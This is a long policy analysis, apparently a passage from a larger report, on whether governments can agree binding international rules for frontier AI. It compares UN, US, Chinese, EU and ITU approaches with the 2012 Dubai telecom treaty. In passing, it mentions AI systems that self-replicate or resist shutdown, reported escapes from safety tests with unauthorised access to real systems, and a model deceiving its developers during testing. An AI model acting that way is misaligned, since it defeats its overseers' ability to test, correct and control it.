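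The example about weapons of mass destruction would prohibit only deployment, so a company could still train such a system and keep it in-house. The examples about AI that copies or improves itself without authorisation, and AI that people cannot shut down, would prohibit developing it at all, even inside a laboratory. A ban on development would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to find out what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it.

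The organisers suggested that governments endorse the first red lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. The Geneva meeting ended with only a summary by its chairs. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, and gave them another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

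Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,384 employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a newsletter from Germany's domain registry. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

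### Designs for an international body

The red lines organisers envision a treaty that each government would write into its own law. National regulators would license advanced systems, and an independent international body would check compliance. Researchers have designed several versions of this body, which differ mostly in what it would inspect and how it would treat countries that don't join.

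In 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed certifying countries, an approach based on aviation, where governments can bar airlines from countries with poor oversight. A new international organisation, modelled on the aviation agency ICAO but not run by it, would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and audit each country's regulator. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries the specialised chips that AI developers need.

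If a country let its developers release models without safety tests and failed its audit, its AI companies would lose their customers in every certified country and have trouble buying chips. Its government would then have a strong reason to tighten its rules. National regulators would examine companies' models, so the international body would not need to see them. But the threat depends on the largest markets being in the scheme. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to give up American AI services that their companies use every day, and few would do it.

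A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would send in its own inspectors. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, and the red lines organisers also cite it as a model. The IAEA's statute covers nuclear energy, so states would have to amend it or create a new body for AI.

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. Governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the chip makers' sales records. Developers would keep logs of big training runs, and inspectors would check whether a finished model could have come from the logged run.

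AI inspectors would face problems that nuclear inspectors do not. Nuclear inspectors can measure the U-235 in a container, but an AI safety test that finds nothing dangerous may have missed a danger. A finished model is also a file that someone can copy and move. And because training methods keep improving, a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

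Another option is a treaty among the few states that matter most. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to keep superintelligence from being built too soon, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training, ban some kinds of research and track chips to detect violations. It would not need a UN agency or the votes of 190 other states.

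The distribution of computing power favours this approach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries together have about 10%. A treaty between the US and China would therefore cover most frontier training, while one without them would cover very little. But the two are rivals, and the institute concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

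CeSIA and The Future Society argue that smaller countries can make binding treaties without the great powers, citing the 1997 landmine ban and the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. That is true, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. A similar AI treaty would mostly bind governments with no frontier developers to restrain.

### The call by 21 countries

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

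They want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The last of these tasks is unusual because most treaties set a limit in advance. A meeting triggered by a threshold would let governments postpone the hardest decision until they have more evidence. But they might still fail to agree, and by then the model would already exist.

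The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. It comes close to the joint declaration that the red lines organisers had hoped for by the end of 2026, but it did not open negotiations.

### The United States

The Trump administration has consistently opposed a UN role in regulating AI. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. In Geneva that July the United States sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and economic growth, while most larger delegations sent ministers or other more senior officials.

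President Trump restated the position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but news agencies reported his words differently. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, Associated Press, 2026) reported that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, an Indian news agency, 2026) quoted a White House press pool account that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", which would include national rules as well.

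The Associated Press version fits American policy better, because the administration has accepted some oversight at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September Trump and leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump also told the APEC leaders that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them.

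None of this creates an obligation to another country. The United States does make international arrangements on AI, but they concern trade and supply. In June 2026, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on chips and minerals, it and 34 other nations signed a statement favouring growth in AI. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica at the same summit and signed the call for mandatory testing three months later, so they evidently see no contradiction in backing both.

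### China

China presents itself as the supporter of global rules. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

The day before, 29 states had signed a treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The founders included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia, and by the end of August the organisation had 38 members. According to DENIC, the nine-page treaty gives companies and civil society no role, and Western states have not joined. The organisation is meant to make AI safe, fair and beneficial, and particularly to help poorer countries build their own AI infrastructure.

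Those aims could one day include limits on dangerous models, but nothing in them suggests that China plans to use the organisation to restrict its own developers. Such limits would also be ineffective elsewhere, because the United States is not a member. For now, the organisation gives China a forum where it has more influence than in the UN.

China's restrictions at home are stricter than its international proposals. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The assessment largely covers political and other illegal content and does not test for the loss-of-control and weapons risks on the red lines list.

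### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi and Trump agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Washington could gain that insight even if the talks produce no agreement.

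At a summit in Washington in September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

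Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the US and China should each be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The definition of an incident also matters, because a government might report a model that had broken into foreign computers, which the victims would notice anyway, but not one that had deceived its developers during a test.

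Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi urged coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation, but that the account contained no specific mechanism. The two leaders may have agreed on the phrase but not on its meaning. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. It is unclear whether the officials' talks due that month took place.

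The new channel could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and officials who use it may learn to trust each other, but it does not commit either country to hold back any model. It is often compared to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from June 1963 and did not limit any weapons either. The two governments agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they had been negotiating over tests for years.

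### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU has the strongest binding rules that apply to frontier developers, though they are regional. Under its AI Act, a company must evaluate its most advanced general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

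The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so it covers American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent. But it does not limit how capable a model can be, and it largely does not cover a company that keeps a model for its own use abroad. The EU has also eased other parts of the Act, postponing the obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months.

Internationally, the Commission supports mandatory testing through the 21-country statement. In Geneva in July, its representative called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Member states are divided, however, as France did not join the statement. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had named AI safety a priority, but at their June meeting the leaders agreed on commitments to protect children online and not on binding rules for frontier models.

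The United Kingdom, which hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, also did not sign the statement. Yet in the same week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham may have thought a broker should not sign a text that the United States and China had both declined. He had not said what rules the agreement would contain or whether they would be binding.

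### Developing countries

Developing countries mostly want help building AI capacity rather than limits on frontier models. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on such help, with strong support from the Group of 77. The South Centre, a Geneva organisation that developing countries set up to advise them, repeated the demand in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and asked for financing and measurable progress.

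The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. The published result does not separate rich governments from poor ones, so it is only indirect evidence about the Group of 77, but it does fit what the group's members ask for elsewhere.

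The preference is reasonable. A country without data centres gains little from a ban on training dangerous models unless it expects them to cause harm across borders, and a shortage of electricity or engineers is a more immediate problem. A treaty on frontier safety alone would therefore offer most UN members very little, and they would probably ask for chips, money or access to models in return. The 21 countries seem to have anticipated this, because their statement also calls for access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region.

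### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created two new UN bodies on AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged. It also warned that it may be too late to act by the time there is clear evidence of a danger.

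The panel made no policy recommendations, because its chairs thought these would politicise the evidence. The UN's climate panel has a similar rule, and its first report in 1990 still helped bring about a climate treaty two years later. But that treaty set no binding targets for cutting emissions, so a respected scientific report can start a negotiation without determining its outcome.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups, was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. Both figures are below the UN's membership of 193.

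The United Nations (2026) said beforehand that the Dialogue was meant for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. Delegates could propose a treaty or criticise another government's policy, but they could not adopt rules, order inspections or start formal treaty negotiations. The chairs' summary records themes such as protecting children and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Because it is the chairs' own account, it does not commit any state, even politically.

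The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate does not extend beyond that meeting. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). As part of the secretariat, the ITU helped organise the Dialogue but had no say over policy.

People close to the process do not expect a treaty soon. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said at its summit that week that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

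*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster offers some precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted an IAEA convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents with effects across borders. But the convention covered reporting, which was much easier to accept than limits on building reactors. An AI accident might likewise lead quickly to a duty to report incidents without limiting training.

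In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), the former US State Department lawyer Harold Koh and his colleague Walton treat the AI industry's own warnings as reason enough for urgent legal work.

### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, then under President Biden, signed that day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, though CeSIA and The Future Society describe it as binding on its signatories. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

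Parties to the convention must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must require risk assessments, give people ways to complain, and ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures. Each party must also consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it can decide whether to impose one.

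The convention was possible partly because it requires little that European governments did not already intend to do, and because its drafters left out the most contentious subjects. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train the world's most capable model in a country that had ratified the convention, and the treaty would usually not apply until the company made the model available.

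## How well does the telecom record fit frontier AI?

The telecom record is a good guide to what would happen if a government proposed an AI safety rule at the ITU, but a weaker guide to whether governments will agree on one anywhere. An ITU conference could probably adopt a rule on testing frontier models, but the United States would almost certainly not join, and many of the governments that want such a rule do not want the ITU to make it.

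Suppose a government proposes a new article of the ITRs requiring states to stop developers from releasing any AI model above a set capability until outside evaluators have tested it. The duty would fall on states because the ITU has no direct power over companies.

### Mandate and conference

Opponents would first object that the ITU has no business regulating AI models. Under the ITU Constitution, the ITRs regulate the use of telecommunications, a term that covers any electromagnetic transmission of signs, sounds, images or "intelligence of any nature". "Intelligence" here means information, but the sponsor could argue that every question to a frontier model and every answer is a telecommunication because it travels over a network. By the same reasoning, the ITU could regulate banks and newspapers that operate online. The testing would also happen before the model had sent a customer anything,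 so the opponents would have the better argument.

The Expert Group is a recent precedent. Hill proposed AI duties only for systems used in the telecom network, but some members still said they were outside the group's terms of reference. ITU's final report on the group also records that some members thought it an open question whether and how new technologies fit the ITU's mandate, and saw no need to revise the ITRs to answer it.

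Amending the Constitution would settle the question, but that takes the votes of two-thirds of the accredited delegations with voting rights. If all 179 delegations in Doha could vote, a sponsor would have needed 120 votes, 31 more than the number of states that signed the Dubai treaty. The amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. A sponsor would more likely argue that the existing text was broad enough. The Dubai conference took up spam and security without amending the Constitution.

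The sponsor would then need a treaty conference. If delegates in Doha did not call one, the next regular chance would be the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference, although two-thirds of the members, 130 of 194, could request an extraordinary session sooner. ITU members decided in 2006 to hold the 2012 Dubai conference, and the treaty adopted there took effect in 2015. At that pace, a decision in 2030 would lead to a conference in 2036 and a rule in force in 2039.

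The length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every seven months at the slower rate in the UN panel's report. Even at that rate, it would double about ten times in six years, a thousandfold increase, so the delegates would be regulating systems very unlike the ones the sponsor had in mind.

The Council of the European Union opposes any new treaty conference and supports ITU work on AI only within the existing mandate, mainly with other UN agencies on using AI for sustainable development. In September 2026, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands called for mandatory testing, but they would have to drop the Council's position before the ITU could discuss the proposal.

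### Drafting and the vote

The drafters would have to say which models the rule covers. A fixed threshold in the treaty would soon be out of date, so they might put the threshold in an ITU Recommendation, which engineers could revise. But Recommendations stay voluntary even when the ITRs refer to them, so states would have a binding duty to test models above a threshold that was only voluntary. The Radio Regulations avoid this problem by making certain Recommendations mandatory, and a sponsor could ask the conference to do the same in the ITRs.

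Defining what the evaluators should look for would be even harder. The 2012 treaty excludes content, and the same exclusion would cripple a testing rule because a model's answers are content. An evaluator who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to judge what it writes.

Without the exclusion, a government could require evaluators to also test for political reliability, much as China's security assessment does. The drafters could replace the exclusion with a list of dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Other delegations could then ask for additions, as the African states did in Dubai when they sought the right of access. Developing countries might want access to the tested models or the chips that run them.

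The wording would probably also weaken. As they did on security and spam, states might promise only to "endeavour" to have powerful models evaluated.

A majority of ITU members could plausibly support the rule. Most have no frontier developers, so the rule would put little burden on them, and an offer of training or access would attract more votes. But a majority vote could deepen distrust of the ITU, as it did in 2012. CircleID's *Internet Society Expresses Concern Over Direction of WCIT* (2012) reports a complaint by Lynn St. Amour, then the Internet Society's chief executive, that the conference was acting against assurances that the treaty was not about the Internet.

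The United States might also fight binding AI rules harder than it fought the telecom treaty in Dubai, which it could ignore once others had adopted it. If signatories enforced a testing rule on foreign models, American companies could lose customers. The US government could then campaign against the rule as it did against the shipping agency's Net-Zero Framework.

### Signatures, reservations and enforcement

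The current US government would not sign a binding AI treaty. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter quotes him in *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, a CircleID comparison of the two fields.

Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia would be in a more awkward position. All five want mandatory testing but stayed out of the Dubai treaty. Some might sign an AI treaty to get the rule they had asked for, but they would be giving new powers to an agency whose role they have tried to limit. China signed in Dubai and could sign again without giving up much if "outside evaluators" included its own regulators. The AI treaty could have many signatories and still change very little for American or Chinese developers.

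States that signed could exempt themselves from a provision with a reservation, and other states could then ignore the same provision in return. This discourages reservations somewhat when the rule is about paying phone bills, because a state that reserves the right to pay late may be paid late itself. It would do little to discourage them for AI testing, since other countries would not benefit from releasing untested models in return.

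Governments would also want a defence exemption. The one in the ITU Constitution covers only military radio installations, so the drafters would need new wording. They would probably make it broad, as the Council of Europe did when it left national defence out of its AI treaty. They could still follow the Constitution's rule for military stations that carry public traffic by requiring testing once a developer offered a military model to the public. But the example rule applies only when a model is released, so it would not cover one that a company kept for its own use or supplied only to an army.

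Each government would have to enforce the rule against its own developers, and other governments could do little more than complain, negotiate or seek arbitration. A finding against a government that considers AI vital to its security would probably have as little effect as the Radio Regulations Board's appeals to Russia over jamming.

Article 35 already gives governments a stronger tool, the right to suspend "certain kinds of correspondence", including incoming traffic. A government could use this right to block an untested foreign model. But it would not need a new treaty to do so, and censors can use the same power to block a foreign newspaper.

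### What AI has in common with the Internet dispute

The dispute over the ITU's mandate would be much the same for AI. In an August 2026 paper, the Internet Society opposes extending the mandate into areas that multistakeholder organisations already manage, and most of the governments that refused to sign in Dubai take a similar view. No such organisations manage frontier models, so these governments would have less to defend in AI, but they would still worry about the precedent. If they let the ITU regulate AI models because people reach them over networks, they would find it harder to explain why it should not regulate websites.

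An American refusal would damage an AI treaty more than it damaged the ITRs. The United States produced about 22% of world output in 2012, but the UN panel estimates that it now has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If every other country joined, the treaty would cover the remaining 25%.

The fear of censorship would also return. On 13 December 2012 the Internet Society (2012) called it extremely important that the treaty not extend to content, even though the delegates had already agreed on a sentence excluding content. The fear would be better founded with a testing rule, because evaluators would have to look at content.

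A country that refused to sign an AI treaty would lose as little as the countries that refused to sign the telecom treaty in Dubai, and its developers could keep selling wherever local law allowed.

The status quo is less acceptable to everyone else now than it was in 2012. Most of the states that refused to sign in Dubai liked the Internet as it was and thought the treaty was the danger. The 21 governments that want mandatory testing think the danger comes from the AI systems themselves, which gives them a reason to act that the refusers did not have. But they cannot remove the danger by agreeing among themselves, because most of the leading developers are in other countries.

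### What is different about AI

Every ITU member has a telecom network, so it made some sense for each to have a vote on the rules. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers. This makes a binding agreement easier in one way, because a handful of governments could negotiate it and cover most of the training that matters. But each of them would have something close to a veto. Having so few developer countries improves the prospects for an AI treaty but makes one through the ITU less likely, since a government with frontier developers has little reason to let about 190 others vote on rules that would apply mainly to its own companies.

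Chips could make an AI treaty easier to verify, since inspectors could work from the sales records of very few companies. Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. The Dubai articles had no comparable way to check compliance, since nobody could have measured whether a government was endeavouring to reduce spam.

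But a count of chips would not show what a model can do, or whether anyone had tested it. It would be more useful for checking a limit on the size of training runs than for checking the testing rule in the example. The United States and a few of its partners also control the supply of chips, and can refuse to sell them without asking a UN agency. They already restrict sales to China, which is building its own chip industry in response, so this advantage may shrink before negotiators can use it in a treaty.

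Fear of a shared catastrophe should make an agreement more likely. Delegates in Dubai were mostly afraid of what other governments would do with the treaty, and nobody expected bad telecom rules to kill millions of people. If rival governments thought AI could kill millions, they might accept limits on it that they would never accept on telecoms.

The same fear can make governments less willing to slow AI development. A government that expects AI to decide the next war may worry more about falling behind than about an accident. It would slow down only if it could check that its rivals were slowing down too, so the effect depends largely on verification. For now, the fear favours talks between the United States and China, which can warn each other about incidents without trusting the ITU.

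Finally, AI has no trusted counterpart to ICANN or the IETF. In 2012 a government could refuse the Dubai treaty and point to institutions that already coordinated the Internet's names, addresses and protocols. A government that refused an AI treaty could point only to company policies, national regulators and government institutes that test models, none of which sets rules for developers worldwide. This weakens the case for refusing and leaves work that an international body could do. But a new body could not rely on an established community of independent engineers to write its tests, and much of the expertise belongs to the companies it would have to examine.

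### The Internet as a model for AI

Several writers have asked whether AI could simply borrow the Internet's institutions. Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, also belonged to the UN working group that wrote the definition of Internet governance adopted at Tunis. In CircleID's article, Kleinwächter keeps three parts of that definition for AI:

- governments, companies, engineers and civil society should all take part
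- they should share principles and decisions, and keep code and data open
- they should treat technical and political questions together

Kleinwächter then writes that the risks of AI are higher and more political than those of the Internet, and that AI systems can act with much more autonomy than the Internet's servers and registries. He concludes that AI needs many more rules than the Internet did, because governments could leave the Internet's daily operation to engineers without much risk.

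The conclusion is sensible, but it makes the multistakeholder part harder to keep. Network operators follow IETF standards because otherwise their equipment won't work with other people's. A developer that skips a safety test still has a working model, and may reach the market before a rival that didn't skip it. Safety rules therefore usually need an enforcer that can punish violations, normally a government. Openness is also more complicated for AI, since publishing a dangerous model's code and weights would let anyone run it without safeguards. In a comment below the article, Pari Esfandiari agreed that AI governance could not simply copy Internet governance, and thought the next question was which of its principles still apply.

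Kleinwächter supports the case for regulation by citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who likened AI without rules to a car without brakes or a steering wheel. Cars support that case better than the article makes clear, because they already have binding international rules. A UN regional commission administers a 1958 agreement under which member countries adopt common requirements for brakes, steering and other parts, and accept one another's approvals.

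The United States never joined the 1958 agreement, and American carmakers certify their own compliance with national standards. They still build cars to the UN rules when they sell them in Europe. A similar arrangement for AI could let a developer pass one evaluation and sell in many countries, which would give companies a reason to support it. The weak point is the test, because engineers are much better at measuring a car's brakes than evaluators are at finding every dangerous thing a model can do.

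Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, has suggested ICANN as a possible model for AI. Sophia Bekele, who fought ICANN for years over the domain ".africa", replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that ICANN has a narrow, technical job and was never meant to govern content, data or digital markets. Bekele also called ICANN's version of multistakeholder governance "sovereignty subcontracted". Bekele has an obvious grievance but is right that ICANN's job is narrow and technical, and ICANN's defenders say the same.

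ICANN has unusual power within its narrow job because the Internet has one master list of top-level domains, and a company that wants to run a domain on it has to sign a contract with ICANN. AI has no such list, so a developer can release a model without anyone's permission unless national law requires it, and no central body can take it off the Internet afterwards. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but private companies sell them and governments decide where they may go.

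An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues for an "IETF for AI" along with neutral bodies like those that distribute Internet addresses. It points out that a handful of large companies control AI, whereas no company or government owns the Internet's basic protocols. An open standards body could be useful for the methods AI agents use to identify themselves and exchange data, because these work only if many companies use the same ones. It would do less to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, just as the IETF cannot stop anyone from sending spam.

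*The Power to Govern Ourselves* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) recalls that Internet engineers had already organised themselves around what became the IETF before they and the US government moved the management of names and addresses into private non-profits. Nobody used the word "multistakeholder" while these institutions were forming. Governments that now call for multistakeholder AI governance are borrowing the name of a system that grew out of an existing community of engineers. In AI, by contrast, companies built the leading models privately and compete to sell them, so a neutral institution would have to start by persuading them to give up control.

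CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* asks whether an "IAEA for AI" would repeat the mistakes of ICANN, or whether a distributed system would be safer. This implies that ICANN failed as a single global body, which seems unfair, since it has kept the domain name system working for more than 25 years. The article also asks whether the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", suits a technology whose running code can do immediate harm. It does not suit a dangerous model, because operators can ignore a poor protocol, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

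The current system is roughly a distributed one, with binding law in the EU, registration in China and voluntary arrangements in the United States. It can adapt faster than the ITU, and a mistake in one country does not bind the others. Its main weakness is that developers can work wherever the rules are loosest.

The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Its *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* draws lessons from the UN's information society summits, including what to avoid. The clearest warning is probably the vague promise of "enhanced cooperation" made at Tunis. An equally vague promise of "human control" over AI could leave governments arguing for just as long.

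### Objections to predicting from Dubai

The most obvious objection is that Dubai is a single case, and one that appeals to sceptics because it failed. A case chosen for its failure can't be used to estimate how often treaties fail. It can still show how a treaty fails, and most of the predictions about the testing rule are based on that. The ITU's rules on votes, consent and reservations would be the same for AI as they were for spam.

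Other cases add a little evidence. Kleinwächter recounts two earlier UN projects on information that failed. The early Cold War derailed a 1948 conference on freedom of information. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries sought a "New World Information and Communication Order", but the effort ended in a conflict between supporters of media control and supporters of the free flow of information. The information society summits of 2003 and 2005 reached agreement, but only on non-binding texts.

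Like Dubai, these cases were about who controls information, so they are better evidence about a treaty on what chatbots may say than about one on biological weapons tests. The 1988 version of the ITRs, which dealt mainly with phone services and charges, won wide acceptance, including from the United States. So the ITU can produce a widely accepted treaty on telecoms, but that does not help a sponsor who wants to use the ITU for something else.

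American policy could also change. The United States defended the ITRs in 2008 and refused the new version in 2012. It left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, while the Trump administration rejects global AI rules. The ITU's slowness strengthens this objection, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and a conference called in 2030 would meet under a later president.

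The change that matters most here, a shift in the US view of intergovernmental control, is also the least likely. When the Obama administration gave up its oversight of ICANN in 2016, it had needed two years to overcome opposition at home. According to Georgia Tech, it won partly by presenting an independent ICANN as a safeguard against countries that wanted a more direct role for governments. So the United States gave up its oversight without changing its view of intergovernmental control.

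The Trump administration has also stayed active in the ITU. Alexander, the former US official who managed the ICANN handover, notes that the United States won seats in Doha on both the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. A future president could well support a binding AI agreement, perhaps with China or a group of allies, and still see no reason to place it under the ITU.

The strongest objection is that a serious accident could change what governments will accept. The sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 is a good example from the telecom record. Less than two months later, an international radio conference opened in London, where delegates required ships to exchange radio messages regardless of whose equipment they carried. The dominant company, Marconi, had long resisted this. But governments had planned the conference before the disaster and had worked on the problem for years,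 so they already had a draft and an obvious remedy. Frontier AI has several drafts, but no treaty conference and no test that evaluators can fully rely on.

The accident would also have to lead governments to turn to the ITU. The Snowden leaks of 2013 were the biggest shock to Internet governance since Dubai, yet Brazil took its complaint to ICANN and the São Paulo meeting, and the ITU gained no new authority. After an AI accident, governments would probably turn first to their own regulators and to the countries whose developers were involved.
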